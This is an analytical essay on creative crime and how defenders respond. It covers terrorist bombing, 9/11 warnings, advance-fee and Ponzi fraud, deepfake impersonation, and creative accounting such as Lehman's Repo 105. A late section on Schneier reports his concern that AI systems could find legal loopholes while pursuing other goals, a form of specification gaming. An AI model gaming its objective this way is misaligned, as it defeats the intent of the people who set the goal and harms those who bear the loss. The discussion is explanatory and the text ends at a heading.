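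The IRA moved first, and the army took several years to catch up, during which many people died. After that, both sides kept improving. Fewer bomb disposal soldiers died in later years even though the IRA's expertise was growing, so it is misleading to judge either side's progress alone.

The army had the advantage because it could keep learning. By 2007 it had dealt with more than 56,000 incidents involving explosives and made more than 6,300 improvised bombs safe. Each incident was a chance to find out what had changed. The IRA could learn from its failures too, but it had few experts and risked losing them.

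The Provisional IRA formally ended its campaign in 2005, but smaller, separate republican groups have continued. According to a commentary published by the defence think tank RUSI, the threat from violent republicans has adapted over time, and bomb-related incidents doubled in the year to the end of July 2026. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that these groups have found new methods, since they may be using old ones more often.

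### What defenders can do, and what it costs

If a method works because its targets don't know about it, defenders can make it lose its effect sooner by warning them. On September 11 the authorities did this badly. At 9:07 air traffic controllers in Boston asked their national command centre to warn planes in the air, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the centre did so. Some officials at the Federal Aviation Administration told the commissioners that warning pilots was the airlines' job. The commissioners found no sign that American Airlines sent any cockpit warnings that day. Passengers on United 93 learned about the attacks from their families, who told them more than the government had told the pilots.

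Some information shared quickly will be wrong. On the morning of September 11, 2001, most of the reports the airlines received about other flights were mistaken, and controllers worried about a Delta flight that nobody had hijacked. Pilots who received a warning about every suspicion would soon stop taking warnings seriously. Companies also dislike reporting crimes against themselves because it embarrasses them. A description precise enough to help a designer fix a weakness may also help a thief who hasn't yet found it.

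Defenders can also try to anticipate the next variant of a method. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, had held exercises before 2001 in which terrorists used aircraft as weapons. But the planners assumed the plane would come from abroad, which would leave time to identify it and send up fighters. They had anticipated the general method but weren't ready for the version Al-Qaeda used. Ekblom therefore recommends preparing for a wide range of futures instead of relying on one prediction. This costs more, and much of the money goes on preparing for attacks that never come. He also warns against "over-engineering", in which designers keep adding protection against increasingly unlikely countermoves.

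The most durable defense removes something that a whole family of methods needs. Anyone who wants to fly a captured plane into a target has to get into the cockpit, as the September 11 hijackers did. After the attacks, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which work against such a plan whether or not the passengers have heard of it. But in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used the reinforced door to lock his captain out and crashed the plane in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

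RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), a study of how terrorists try to overcome defensive technologies, raised the same general problem. American City & County's *Designing systems to guard against terrorism* says in its summary of the study that designers should expect attackers to turn some defences against their users. Blocking one type of method can also push attackers towards a more harmful one. Ekblom adds that defenders must respect rights, keep the economy running and avoid frightening people, while many terrorists accept no such limits.

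### Why some old methods keep working

A method can still work after it becomes widely known. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The attack was world news within hours, and attackers have since driven vehicles into crowds in Berlin, London, Barcelona and New Orleans, among other places. Phishing, in which fraudsters pose as a trusted organisation to get passwords or money, dates from the 1990s and still works despite decades of warnings.

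Pedestrians can do little with their knowledge of vehicle attacks. An airline passenger who learned about the September 11 method could act on it at once, but someone at a Christmas market can't watch every passing lorry. A city can't put barriers on every street, because deliveries and ambulances have to get through, so it must choose which places to protect. The Emirates football stadium in London, for example, has a large metal "Arsenal" sign that is also designed to stop a lorry. An attacker can look for an unprotected place instead.

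A familiar method can still surprise people. Ekblom contrasts flying an airliner into a tower, which most people hadn't imagined, with a shooting, where people know the method but not the time or place. Publicity removes surprise about the method but does much less to reduce surprise about the time and place.

Phishing persists partly because failed attempts cost almost nothing. Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages, and public warnings have cut the share of people who fall for them from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Each message is now only a tenth as effective, but the fraudster still gets 100 victims and makes a profit. The public also never fully learns to avoid phishing, because new people keep coming online and even well-informed people are sometimes careless. A hijacker who needs every passenger to stay seated is in a much weaker position, because the plan can fail if even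 a few resist.

People who can stop a method may decide that doing so isn't worth the cost. The supermarket owners in Ekblom's example knew about shoplifting and could have gone back to counter service, but theft cost them less than the lost sales would have. In other cases the people who would pay for a fix don't suffer from the crime, as when a car maker would have to pay for better locks but the owner loses the car. A fix can also take years to reach everyone. In 1997 Ekblom estimated that replacing half the cars on British roads took about ten years, so even if every new car had been secure from then on, thieves could have kept using their old methods on the older ones.

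## How new frauds are devised

*Consumer Fraud* (2023) defines fraud as the use of deception to gain a financial advantage. Cropley and Cropley think creative crime is easiest to see in fraud, and devote a chapter of *Creativity and Crime* to scams and swindles. They judge a fraud as a product, by much the same criteria as an attack, except that "genesis" roughly replaces generalizability. Conduct presented as legal, such as creative accounting, raises different questions.

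Cropley and Cropley also break a fraud into structural elements. Fraud examiners commonly name three: taking the money, concealing the theft, and converting the proceeds into something the fraudster can safely spend. A scheme can be more ingenious in one element than in another. Reis, for example, obtained his banknotes brilliantly but disposed of them carelessly.

One of the chapter's cases is J. Lloyd Haigh, who supplied wire for the Brooklyn Bridge in the 1870s. After inspectors approved good wire, Haigh's men swapped it for rejected wire on the way to the site. By the time anyone noticed, workers had spun much of the bad wire into the cables. The chief engineer, Washington Roebling, had not foreseen the fraud, but he had designed the cables to be six times as strong as necessary, so he could leave the bad wire in place. He made Haigh supply extra wire at his own expense.

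### A victim who helps and may never know

Many fraudsters, unlike bombers, need their victims to cooperate by signing a contract, sending money or keeping a secret, so they have to devise a persuasive story as part of the fraud. Embezzlers and card thieves can often manage without this cooperation. Duke University's *Typologies of Fraud* sorts common techniques by the mental shortcuts they exploit. For example, people treat a good address and respectable directors as signs of honesty, so fraudsters rent the address and recruit decoy directors. Some also pretend to investigate fraud.

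Unlike terrorists, who usually want an audience, fraudsters do best if nobody learns that a crime took place, so a successful fraud can stay novel for years. Even victims who find out may be too embarrassed to report it, like the companies Ekblom describes.

Secrecy also distorts the historical record. Histories of fraud omit the schemes that worked best, whereas databases of terrorism mostly omit the plots that failed. The famous fraudsters are the ones who got caught, and there is no way of knowing how typical they are.

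### A small stock of structures

Cropley and Cropley's chapter also covers a much older fraud. According to the Roman architect Vitruvius, King Hiero II of Syracuse gave a goldsmith gold for a crown and later suspected him of replacing some of it with silver. The crown weighed what it should, so Hiero asked Archimedes to find another test. The goldsmith and Haigh used the same method about two thousand years apart. Each knew what the buyer would check and delivered something cheaper that would pass.

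English law now relies on new frauds mostly having old structures. In 2002 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, wrote of fraudsters' "inexhaustible ingenuity" and warned that a law made up of specific offences would always lag behind technology and commerce. *Can the General Fraud Offence 'Get the Law Right'?* explains that the Fraud Act 2006 instead created a general offence, which covers the basic elements of fraud and is deliberately not tied to any particular activity.

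One example is advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum to receive a large one that doesn't exist. Eugène Vidocq, a French criminal who became a detective in the early nineteenth century, described "Jerusalem letters", in which swindlers asked for help to recover hidden treasure. Loqiva's *Cybercrime and Punishment*, a company blog post, quotes him as saying that 20 in every 100 letters got an answer. Vidocq often embellished, so the figure may be too high.

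By the end of the century the usual version was the "Spanish prisoner". The swindler wrote that a wealthy man was in jail in Spain and would share his fortune with whoever paid to free him. The new part was the rescue, which let victims feel generous as well as greedy.

In the 1980s swindlers in Nigeria replaced the prisoner with a lawyer or an official who needed a foreigner's help to move a fortune abroad. SC Magazine's *419 its a magic number* explains that this version is called "419" after the section of Nigeria's criminal code on obtaining property by false pretences. The swindlers often said the money had been stolen from the state. Victims who thought they had agreed to help launder it had a reason not to go to the police, so the new story also made the fraud easier to conceal.

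E-mail removed the cost of paper and stamps, so swindlers could profit from response rates as low as those of phishing. *Folklore and Crime* (Conn, 2019) uses advance-fee fraud as a case study. A folklore approach suits this fraud because swindlers keep the plot and change the details, as storytellers do with folk tales.

### From Ponzi to Madoff

In a Ponzi scheme, the organiser pays earlier investors with money from later ones and pretends the payments come from profits. Duke University's typology calls such payments "bait", because they persuade investors to stay in and tell their friends. William Miller ran such a scheme in Brooklyn in 1899, promising 10% a week, before Charles Ponzi gave it its name in Boston in 1920. Ponzi came up with a better explanation for the profits. He said he was buying postal reply coupons in countries with weak currencies and exchanging them for American stamps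 worth more than he had paid. This was possible in principle, but the world had far too few coupons to support his business. He took in about $15 million in less than a year.

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, used the same structure as Ponzi but promised smaller returns. Ponzi had offered 50% in 45 days. If investors leave their money in and earn that return, the amount the organiser owes them doubles about every 77 days, and he soon runs out of new investors. Madoff reported steady returns of roughly 10% a year. At that rate, the debt takes more than seven years to double. The modest returns also looked respectable. He sometimes turned investors away, which made others keener to get in.

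Madoff's scheme lasted at least 15 years, until the 2008 financial crisis led clients to ask for about $7 billion that he didn't have. By then, his false statements showed about $65 billion in their accounts. The analyst Harry Markopolos had been telling the Securities and Exchange Commission since 2000 that the returns were too smooth to be real. The Commission's inspector general later found that its staff had never checked Madoff's trades with an independent party.

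Madoff's fraud should score low on novelty and high on elegance by Cropley and Cropley's criteria. It was exploratory in Boden's terms, since a slow Ponzi scheme had always been possible under the existing rules. But it had the same basic flaw as Ponzi's, in that neither man could stop without exposing himself.

### Why some scam messages are implausible

By the 2000s almost everyone with an e-mail account had heard of the Nigerian scam. Fraudsters could easily have named another country, yet many kept saying they were from Nigeria, as StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) points out. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, explains why this could be profitable. It starts from the fact that fraudsters make mistakes too. Someone who replies and eventually pays is a true positive, while someone who replies, takes up hours of the fraudster's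 time and then backs out is a false positive.

The fraudster's profit is:

Profit = *N*[*d*·*t*·*G* − (1 − *d*)·*f*·*C*]

Here *N* is the number of people contacted and *d* is the share of them who would pay if the fraudster pursued them. A share *t* of those potential payers reply, and each brings in *G*. A share *f* of everyone else reply, and each wastes *C*. Sending the messages costs so little that the formula leaves it out.

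Suppose a fraudster contacts 100,000 people, of whom one in 1,000 would pay. Each payer is worth $2,000, and each reply from someone who won't pay costs the fraudster $20. These figures and the reply rates below are invented.

| | Plausible message | Implausible message |
|---|---|---|
| Potential payers who reply (*t*) | 90% | 40% |
| Others who reply (*f*) | 10% | 0.5% |
| Payers found | 90 | 40 |
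| Income | $180,000 | $80,000 |
| Wasted replies | 9,990 | About 500 |
| Cost of wasted replies | $199,800 | $9,990 |
| Profit or loss | −$19,800 | $70,010 |

The implausible message puts off more than half of the people who would have paid, but nearly all of those who would have wasted the fraudster's time. People who find the story ridiculous delete it, which leaves the most gullible to reply.

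Setting profit to zero shows that the fraudster makes money only if the message's selectivity, *t*/*f*, is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*/(*dG*), which here is about 10. The plausible message has a ratio of 9 and the implausible one 80. If only one person in 10,000 would pay, the required ratio rises to about 100, and both messages lose money. The fraudster then needs an even more selective message, which will miss more of the few payers there are. Herley therefore finds that a tenfold fall in the density of victims can cut the number found by a factor of 1,000.

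Herley also argues that when victims are rare, a new fraudster must find many of them to learn how to pick them out, but can't find that many without already knowing how. This is a good reason to copy a story that already works, and it may help explain why frauds use so few structures.

The model shows that an implausible message can be profitable, but not that anyone wrote one for that reason. Fraudsters may have copied messages that brought in money, while those whose messages earned less gave up. If so, the message became effective by trial and error, and its creativity is hard to credit to any one person.

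Defenders can make fraud less profitable by increasing the number of wasted replies or the cost of each one. In this example, the implausible message is no longer profitable if each wasted reply costs the fraudster more than about $160, or if there are 4,000 of them instead of 500. Volunteers known as scambaiters answer fraudsters to use up their time. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced "Daisy", an AI system that keeps phone fraudsters talking with rambling stories about things like knitting.

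But fraudsters can automate their side as well. If software handled the early conversation and cut the cost of a wasted reply to $1, the plausible message would make $170,010 and the implausible one about $79,500. With these figures, the plausible message earns more whenever a wasted reply costs less than about $10.54. As replies get cheaper, fraudsters should have less reason to send absurd messages, and advice to look out for them will protect fewer people.

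### The deepfake call

Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center grew from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024, and fraud made up about 83% of the 2024 total. Part of the rise could come from more victims reporting their losses.

One of the best-documented frauds using deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the engineering firm Arup received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He suspected a scam, but then he joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

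Fraudsters had already been posing as company bosses by phone and e-mail for years, usually to request an urgent and confidential payment. A false face on a video call wasn't new either. Between 2015 and 2017, a gang impersonated the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, sometimes wearing a silicone mask on Skype. They asked wealthy people to help pay ransoms for French hostages, a story close to the Spanish prisoner's, and took about €55 million.

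The new element at Arup seems to have been a whole meeting of familiar people. Someone who doubts an e-mail will often want to see the sender or ask a colleague, and the fake meeting appeared to let the employee do both. The method was old, since the fraudsters satisfied the victim's check, as Hiero's goldsmith did. But the deepfake was a new medium, and it defeated a check that had previously worked fairly well. Calling back on a known number would still have exposed the fraud.

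A fraud can be new in how the work is organised, as well as in its structure or medium. In *The industrialisation of fraud*, Collins (2026) argues for studying fraud as part of the wider social and economic changes of the digital economy, and calls the result "industrialised fraud". The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are an extreme case. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. In Herley's terms, forced labour lowers the cost of a wasted reply, so the gangs can afford to spend weeks winning the trust of people who may never pay. This way of organising fraud is at least as important an innovation as the deepfake, even if the individual messages don't look new.

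### Do creative people cheat more?

Cropley and Cropley discuss the "fraud triangle", an idea based on the criminologist Donald Cressey's interviews with imprisoned embezzlers. Its three sides are financial pressure, opportunity, and a rationalisation that lets the embezzler keep thinking of himself as honest. Creativity might help with the rationalisation as well as the opportunity.

Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely ran five experiments to test whether creative people cheat more. In *The Dark Side of Creativity* (2012; the article, not the collection of that name), they reported that people with creative personalities cheated more, and that creativity predicted cheating better than intelligence did. In one task, participants judged which side of a square had more dots, but earned more for choosing the right-hand side even when it had fewer.

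This result needs support from other researchers, because other work by Gino and Ariely has been called into question. In 2021 the psychologists who run the blog Data Colada showed that data in a different 2012 paper by Gino, Ariely and others were fabricated. In 2023 they alleged tampering in four papers that Gino had co-written, one of them about whether cheating makes people more creative. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after its own investigation. Both Gino and Ariely deny falsifying data. The article on creative personalities was not among these papers, and its data may be sound.

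According to PsyPost's *More creative people tend to also be more unethical*, the meta-analysis *Creativity and unethicality* (Storme, Celik and Myszkowski, 2021) covered 36 studies and found a positive link between the two that did not depend on how researchers measured creativity or on participants' age, sex or social status. There were too few studies to examine why the link exists. Another meta-analysis, of 278 effects from 23 articles, found a positive link between creativity and ethicality. Both results could be right if the studies measured different things, since a person can work well in an honest company and still cheat in a laboratory game.

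*The Gray Side of Creativity* offers another way to reconcile mixed findings. Its three studies examine whether a creative personality leads to unethical behaviour only when something in the situation activates it.

*Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty* (Reis, Pfister and colleagues, 2023), one of the more direct tests, found no effect of creative thinking on cheating. In the study, 450 adults did a task that called for divergent, convergent or simple rule-based thinking. Before and after it, they played the "mind game", in which players make a choice in their heads and then report whether it matched the outcome. Players can lie without anyone knowing, but researchers can estimate cheating across the group by comparing its reports with chance. Cheating rose between the two rounds, but there was no credible evidence that it rose more after creative thinking. People who were more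 creative in general did not cheat more either.

Claiming a false match takes no ingenuity, however, so such games measure willingness to cheat better than skill at devising a fraud. Madoff's staff, by contrast, had to invent trading records that stayed consistent across thousands of accounts for years. The game in *Norm, gender, and bribe-giving* is a little closer to real corruption. Participants who did more creative work also offered larger bribes, but the researchers note that some may have thought they were just making a business deal.

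## Creative accounting and creative compliance

Creative compliance means meeting the letter of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Creative accounting does this with company accounts, presenting them misleadingly while claiming to follow the accounting rules. Unlike a fraudster, a company can mislead people without lying, by using real transactions that its lawyers are ready to defend. UNSW's *Deferred Prosecutions* credits the term "creative compliance" to the socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet. She and Christopher Whelan developed the idea in a 1991 article, "The Elusive Spirit of the Law", and in a 1999 book, *Creative Accounting and the Cross-Eyed Javelin Thrower*.

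McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes four ways to respond to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly, and others grumble and pay. Some hide their income, which is plain non-compliance. Those with enough money can ask lawyers to rearrange their affairs so that the tax no longer seems to apply. This is creative compliance, which appeals to them because they can defend it as "perfectly legal".

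Whether a scheme is legal remains unknown until a court decides, and often nobody brings a case. Even if the scheme fails in court, people rarely call its users fraudsters, because they argued about the law instead of ignoring it. McBarnet has called this "fraud insurance". EBSCO's *Accounting Fraud (Creative Accounting)* notes that people often use "accounting fraud" and "creative accounting" interchangeably, although it places creative accounting in a grey area beside fraud. *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* similarly reports that some people see tax avoidance as mere planning, while others see it as something close to evasion.

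### Working to the letter of a rule

Creative compliers start by finding exactly where a rule draws the line. According to McBarnet, advisers look for gaps in the law, express exemptions, and rigid definitions or thresholds. They then build a transaction that falls on the favourable side of the line.

When the British government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the VAT as a business, and sold the institution hot water, which carried no VAT.

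In another British case, employers avoided national insurance contributions, a payroll charge, by paying bonuses in shares. The government extended the charge to payments in commodities traded on a recognised exchange. Employers then switched to fine wine, which staff could also sell at once but which was not traded on a recognised exchange.

The "orphan subsidiary" shows the same method in company accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a parent company had to include another company's debts and losses in its group accounts if it owned more than half of that company's equity or controlled who sat on that company's board. A parent could avoid this by setting up a company with its bank, each holding half the shares and appointing half the directors. The parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's directors had one, so the parent won every vote but could still leave the company's debts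 out of its group accounts. Well-known British companies routinely used such devices in the 1980s to keep borrowing out of their accounts.

The company next gets a professional opinion. A letter from a leading barrister gives it a case to present if anyone objects. The company then discloses as little as the rules allow, or discloses it where few people will look. McBarnet describes companies that gave the true picture in the notes to their accounts, while the numbers that banks and analysts use to calculate their ratios were literally compliant but misleading.

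Most creative accounting and creative compliance is exploratory creativity in Boden's terms. The rules of a conceptual space are usually hard to specify, as they were for counterfeiting, but a statute states them in writing. The adviser looks for something the wording has always allowed.

### Repo 105

The best-documented case is Repo 105, an accounting device used by Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, reconstructed it from internal e-mails, accounts and interviews (*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, 2010).

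Investment banks borrow for short periods through repurchase agreements, or "repos". The bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This is treated as a loan with the securities as collateral, so they stay on the bank's balance sheet and the bank records a debt.

An American accounting standard, SFAS 140, allowed a bank to record a repo as a sale if it had given up control of the securities. The test depended partly on whether the bank had received enough cash to cover substantially all the cost of replacing them. Under the standard, arrangements with collateral worth between 98% and 102% of the cash typically left the bank in control. Lehman therefore handed over at least $105 of bonds, or $108 of shares, for every $100 of cash. It reasoned that the cash was too little to replace the securities, so it had given up control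 and could record the loan as a sale. The lenders had not usually asked for the extra collateral.

Lehman also needed a legal opinion that the deal was a true sale, but could not find an American law firm willing to write one. The London firm Linklaters gave an opinion under English law, addressed to Lehman's European arm for its sole benefit. The American parts of the bank then passed their securities to the European arm, which carried out the transactions for them.

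Lehman used the cash it received for the securities to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended, which lowered its debts relative to its capital. The relabelling alone would not have done this, since cash had replaced the securities. A few days into the new quarter, Lehman borrowed again, bought the securities back and returned them to its balance sheet.

Investors were watching Lehman's net leverage, which is its net assets divided by its tangible equity. In round figures close to Lehman's own, a bank with $390 billion of net assets and $28 billion of equity has a ratio of 13.9. If $50 billion of assets disappears for a week, the ratio falls to 12.1. Valukas gives these figures for Lehman's last three reported quarters:

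| Quarter ended | Removed by Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Under its own procedures, Lehman considered a change of 0.1 in the ratio, or about $1.8 billion, big enough to justify reopening the books. The May figure was 28 times that amount.

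The bank was under pressure because it couldn't sell its property and mortgage assets without heavy losses, and selling them cheaply would have cast doubt on the value of the rest. Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo with the same securities, and Valukas concluded that its only purpose was to improve the accounts. The e-mails support his conclusion. Near the end of one quarter, a manager asked for another $2 billion of reductions and added, "Cost is irrelevant". Bart McDade, who later became Lehman's president, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on".

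Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140, because he thought the answer didn't matter. American courts have held that accounts can follow every specific rule and still mislead. Lehman also stated in its accounts that it treated repos as loans, which was untrue of the tens of billions of dollars' worth it had booked as sales. Its chief financial officer told analysts she was trying to give them "a great amount of transparency", but did not mention Repo 105. Lehman is therefore a poor example of pure creative compliance, since the scheme might have met the letter of one rule but depended on a false statement elsewhere.

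Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, reviewed the Repo 105 policy but not the transactions. Its lead partner called the review "theoretical" and said the audit did not require the firm to consider the transactions' volume or timing. Lehman's directors told Valukas that they had not known about the practice. One said the volume required disclosure and further investigation. Another said he would have wanted to know only if the transactions were huge and fraudulent, and didn't consider $50 billion significant.

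Valukas found enough evidence for a court to consider claims against several executives and the auditor, but prosecutors never charged any Lehman executive over Repo 105. In 2011 the American standard-setters removed the test that Lehman had relied on, so the amount of collateral no longer decided whether a repo was a sale. The method was hardly new by then. Lehman had used it since about 2001, and by late 2007 its staff believed that no other large investment bank still did.

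### Enron's special-purpose entities

The energy company Enron kept debts off its balance sheet by placing them in special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a single deal. Accounting practice at the time let a company leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets, even if the rest was borrowed.

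In 1997 Enron used an entity called Chewco to buy out an investor in one of its partnerships. An Enron employee ran Chewco, and a side agreement meant that more than half of the supposed outside equity wasn't really at risk. Chewco therefore failed the 3% test. When Enron admitted this in November 2001, it had to add $628 million to its reported debt for 2000 alone, and it filed for bankruptcy within a month.

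Chewco broke the rules, but the rules themselves were also a problem. If the 3% had been genuine and control independent, the same debts could have stayed hidden, and Enron's investors would hardly have been better informed. In 2003 the standard-setters shifted the emphasis from a fixed percentage to who would bear most of an entity's losses or receive most of its gains. McBarnet (2006), in *After Enron will 'Whiter than White Collar Crime' Still Wash?*, asked whether businesses could still claim after the scandal that creative compliance was distinct from crime.

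### Why regulators keep changing their approach

The simplest way to close a loophole is to write a more detailed rule. But McBarnet argues that creative compliance works particularly well against detailed rules, because advisers can read them as recipes for avoidance. The rule about traded commodities closed one gap, but employers could also learn from it what kind of payment would escape the charge. Ekblom describes the same arms race between designers and thieves, though a legislature, unlike a designer, must publish its defences in full.

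Enforcing a precise rule strictly can even create a loophole. In the Argyll case of 1981, British authorities successfully prosecuted directors who had included in their group accounts a company they had not yet fully acquired. The directors argued that they already controlled it in substance. The government then stated that companies must stick to the exact definitions. Other companies used the case to argue that the law obliged them to leave their orphan subsidiaries out of their group accounts.

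Britain tried broader definitions in 1989. A parent had to include in its group accounts any entity in which it had a "participating interest" and over which it actually exercised control. Legislators deliberately refused to define these terms further. Companies responded with the "deadlocked joint venture", in which two firms each owned half and claimed that neither was in control.

Regulators also told companies to report the substance of a transaction and not only its legal form. British judges had taken a similar approach to tax in the 1980s, beginning with the Ramsay case. The scheme in that case was a circle of loans, share issues and sales that cancelled one another out and left the taxpayer with an artificial loss. The judges remarked that it was "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Advisers treated these remarks as new rules. In later schemes they added a business purpose,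 recorded it carefully in the minutes, and spread the steps over a longer period.

A general anti-avoidance rule goes further, because it lets the authorities cancel a tax advantage even when the taxpayer has complied with every specific provision. Australia has had one for decades. The British requirement that company accounts give "a true and fair view" has a similar effect, because directors must depart from a specific rule if following it would mislead.

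Uncertain principles can still deter evasion, because companies can't be confident that a scheme will succeed. Sir David Tweedie, a leading British accounting regulator, compared his side to a "cross-eyed javelin thrower" at the Olympics, who may not win but keeps the crowd on the edge of its seats. Suppose a scheme would save a company £10 million if it held up and cost £5 million in fees and penalties if it failed. If a precise rule gives the scheme a 95% chance of success, its expected value is £9.25 million. If a vague principle cuts that chance to 30%, the expected loss is £500,000.

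The same uncertainty affects honest companies, which can't always tell in advance whether an ordinary transaction is allowed. British lawyers and accountants complained that the new approach to tax was retrospective, gave officials too much power and invited arbitrary decisions. These objections are valid because people should be able to know the law before they act, but they also suit anyone who wants a precise rule to get around. The British standard on reporting substance took nine years and four drafts, and the detailed examples that companies demanded gave them new rules to exploit.

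Vague powers are also difficult to use. A regulator that loses in court may encourage many copies of the scheme it challenged, and even a victory produces a judgment that advisers can study. By 2001 the British panel that policed company accounts had never used the "true and fair" principle against creative compliance, although it had announced that it would. Its chairman called the panel's powers "draconian". McBarnet compares such powers to those of the Wizard of Oz, which impressed people as long as nobody saw the man behind them, but powers that regulators never use eventually stop deterring people.

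Prosecutors have been inventive too. Since Enron, they have used negotiated settlements, which UNSW calls "creative enforcement", to change how companies behave without going to trial.

McBarnet concludes that no wording of the law will be enough to prevent creative compliance while companies and their advisers treat the law as raw material, and she wants them to see it as legitimate policy instead. Her diagnosis is plausible, since a loophole has no effect until somebody looks for it. Her remedy is weaker, because an adviser who respects the purpose of the law may lose clients to one who doesn't. Principles backed by occasional enforcement seem likely to work better than detailed rules alone, though the British experience shows how easily enforcement can lapse.

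### Whether this is malevolent creativity

Malevolent creativity requires a deliberate intention to harm. Most creative compliers want to save money or look stronger, and would probably be just as happy if nobody suffered. By that standard, their work is closer to negative creativity. Most of these schemes would still fit the wider 1999 definition by James, Clark and Cropanzano, which included gaining an unfair advantage.

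One way to test whether harm is intended is to ask whether the plan would still work if the harm disappeared. A factory that pollutes a river could make its product just as well if the pollution vanished. A tax scheme would not work without the harm, because the taxpayer's gain is the government's loss. Yet the taxpayer wants the money, not the damage to public services, so calling the scheme malevolent seems strained.

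Repo 105 is nearer the boundary. It worked only by making investors, lenders and rating agencies think that Lehman had less debt than it did, so Lehman intended the false belief, even if it hoped that nobody would lose money as a result. Executives who believed the bank would recover could have told themselves that the deception would never hurt anyone. A strict reading of the definition excludes them, which suggests that intention to harm is too narrow a test for preventing such schemes. Their ingenuity is easier to measure. By the functional criteria, the device was effective while it lasted and fairly elegant, since slightly more collateral let Lehman record a loan as a sale.

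### Hacking the rules

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) treats loopholes as a kind of computer hacking. He defines a hack as a clever use of a system that the rules permit but their makers neither intended nor foresaw, at the expense of some other part of the system. "Hacking is not cheating," he writes, because the hacker follows the rules while subverting their intent. This definition covers the orphan subsidiary but not Lehman's false statement about its repos.

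Schneier compares the tax code to software because it takes a year's financial information and computes the tax owed. Both contain mistakes, some of which people can exploit. Technology companies, for example, used the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" to exploit how several countries' tax laws interacted and move profits to places with little or no tax. Tax lawyers and accountants search the tax code for such mistakes, much as hackers search software.

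Software companies can often fix a vulnerability quickly, whereas closing a tax loophole may need a new law. Tax authorities do sometimes respond quickly. At the end of 2017, Americans tried to escape a new limit on deductions by paying their 2018 property taxes early, and the authorities ruled within days that this mostly didn't work. But Schneier (2020), in *Hacking the Tax Code*, points out that if nobody blocks a hack, it can become normal practice, and its users may lobby successfully to make it legal. A tax loophole can therefore become safer with wider use, rather than decaying, because its users form a constituency that wants to keep it.

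Schneier expects AI systems to find such uses much faster than people do. He starts from the fact that machine learning could already find vulnerabilities in software. In a piece for the Belfer Center, he sees no reason why an AI system could not be trained on the world's tax laws and court rulings, or on the rules of financial markets. Dark Reading's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* quotes him as saying that work that takes people months or years might take days or even seconds. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports that he worries less about a system told to find loopholes than about one that finds them while pursuing another goal, a form of specification gaming.

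Tax schemes are harder for an AI system to test than software vulnerabilities. A program that looks for vulnerabilities can test each one by running it. A tax scheme gets its real test from an official or a judge, perhaps years later, so an AI system has much less to learn from. It could produce a long list of arguable schemes with no reliable way to predict which would survive. Those schemes might still cause trouble, because creative compliance often succeeds when nobody contests it. If thousands of new schemes arrived at once, an authority that can take only a few cases to court would be able to contest a smaller share of them.

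Schneier also disagrees with McBarnet about which rules are weakest. He argues that flexible social norms are easier to hack than rigid rules because they are more open to interpretation. Norms may contain more openings, but an opening in a precise rule is usually safer to use, as the £10 million example shows. It would also be easier for an AI system to check a transaction against a fixed threshold than to predict what a judge will consider fair. If so, cheap automated searching for loopholes strengthens the case for principles.

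Governments could run the same search on a draft law before passing it. Schneier has similarly proposed asking ethical hackers to look for loopholes in tax legislation. This would help with drafting mistakes and unforeseen interactions between laws, but it would do less about provisions that lobbyists have persuaded legislators to include.

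## How security analysts try to think of attacks first

The 9/11 Commission concluded in *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the eleventh chapter of its report, that the September 11 attacks revealed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It discussed imagination first, remarking that it "is not a gift usually associated with bureaucracies". The Commission proposed making imagination routine, so that agencies would think about new kinds of attack as part of their ordinary work and wouldn't depend on one inventive official.

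American intelligence agencies already had a method for this, developed after Pearl Harbor and used mainly against the Soviet Union. Analysts think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, then list signs that would point to the most dangerous possibilities. They collect intelligence on those signs where they can, and the government prepares defences or at least a way to get earlier warning.

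The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never applied the method to aircraft used as weapons. The commissioners believed that if it had, it would soon have noticed that the attackers' main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to watch for. In August 2001 agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, and top CIA officials received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on warnings because nobody had set up the warning system to flag flight training.

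### Was imagination what was missing?

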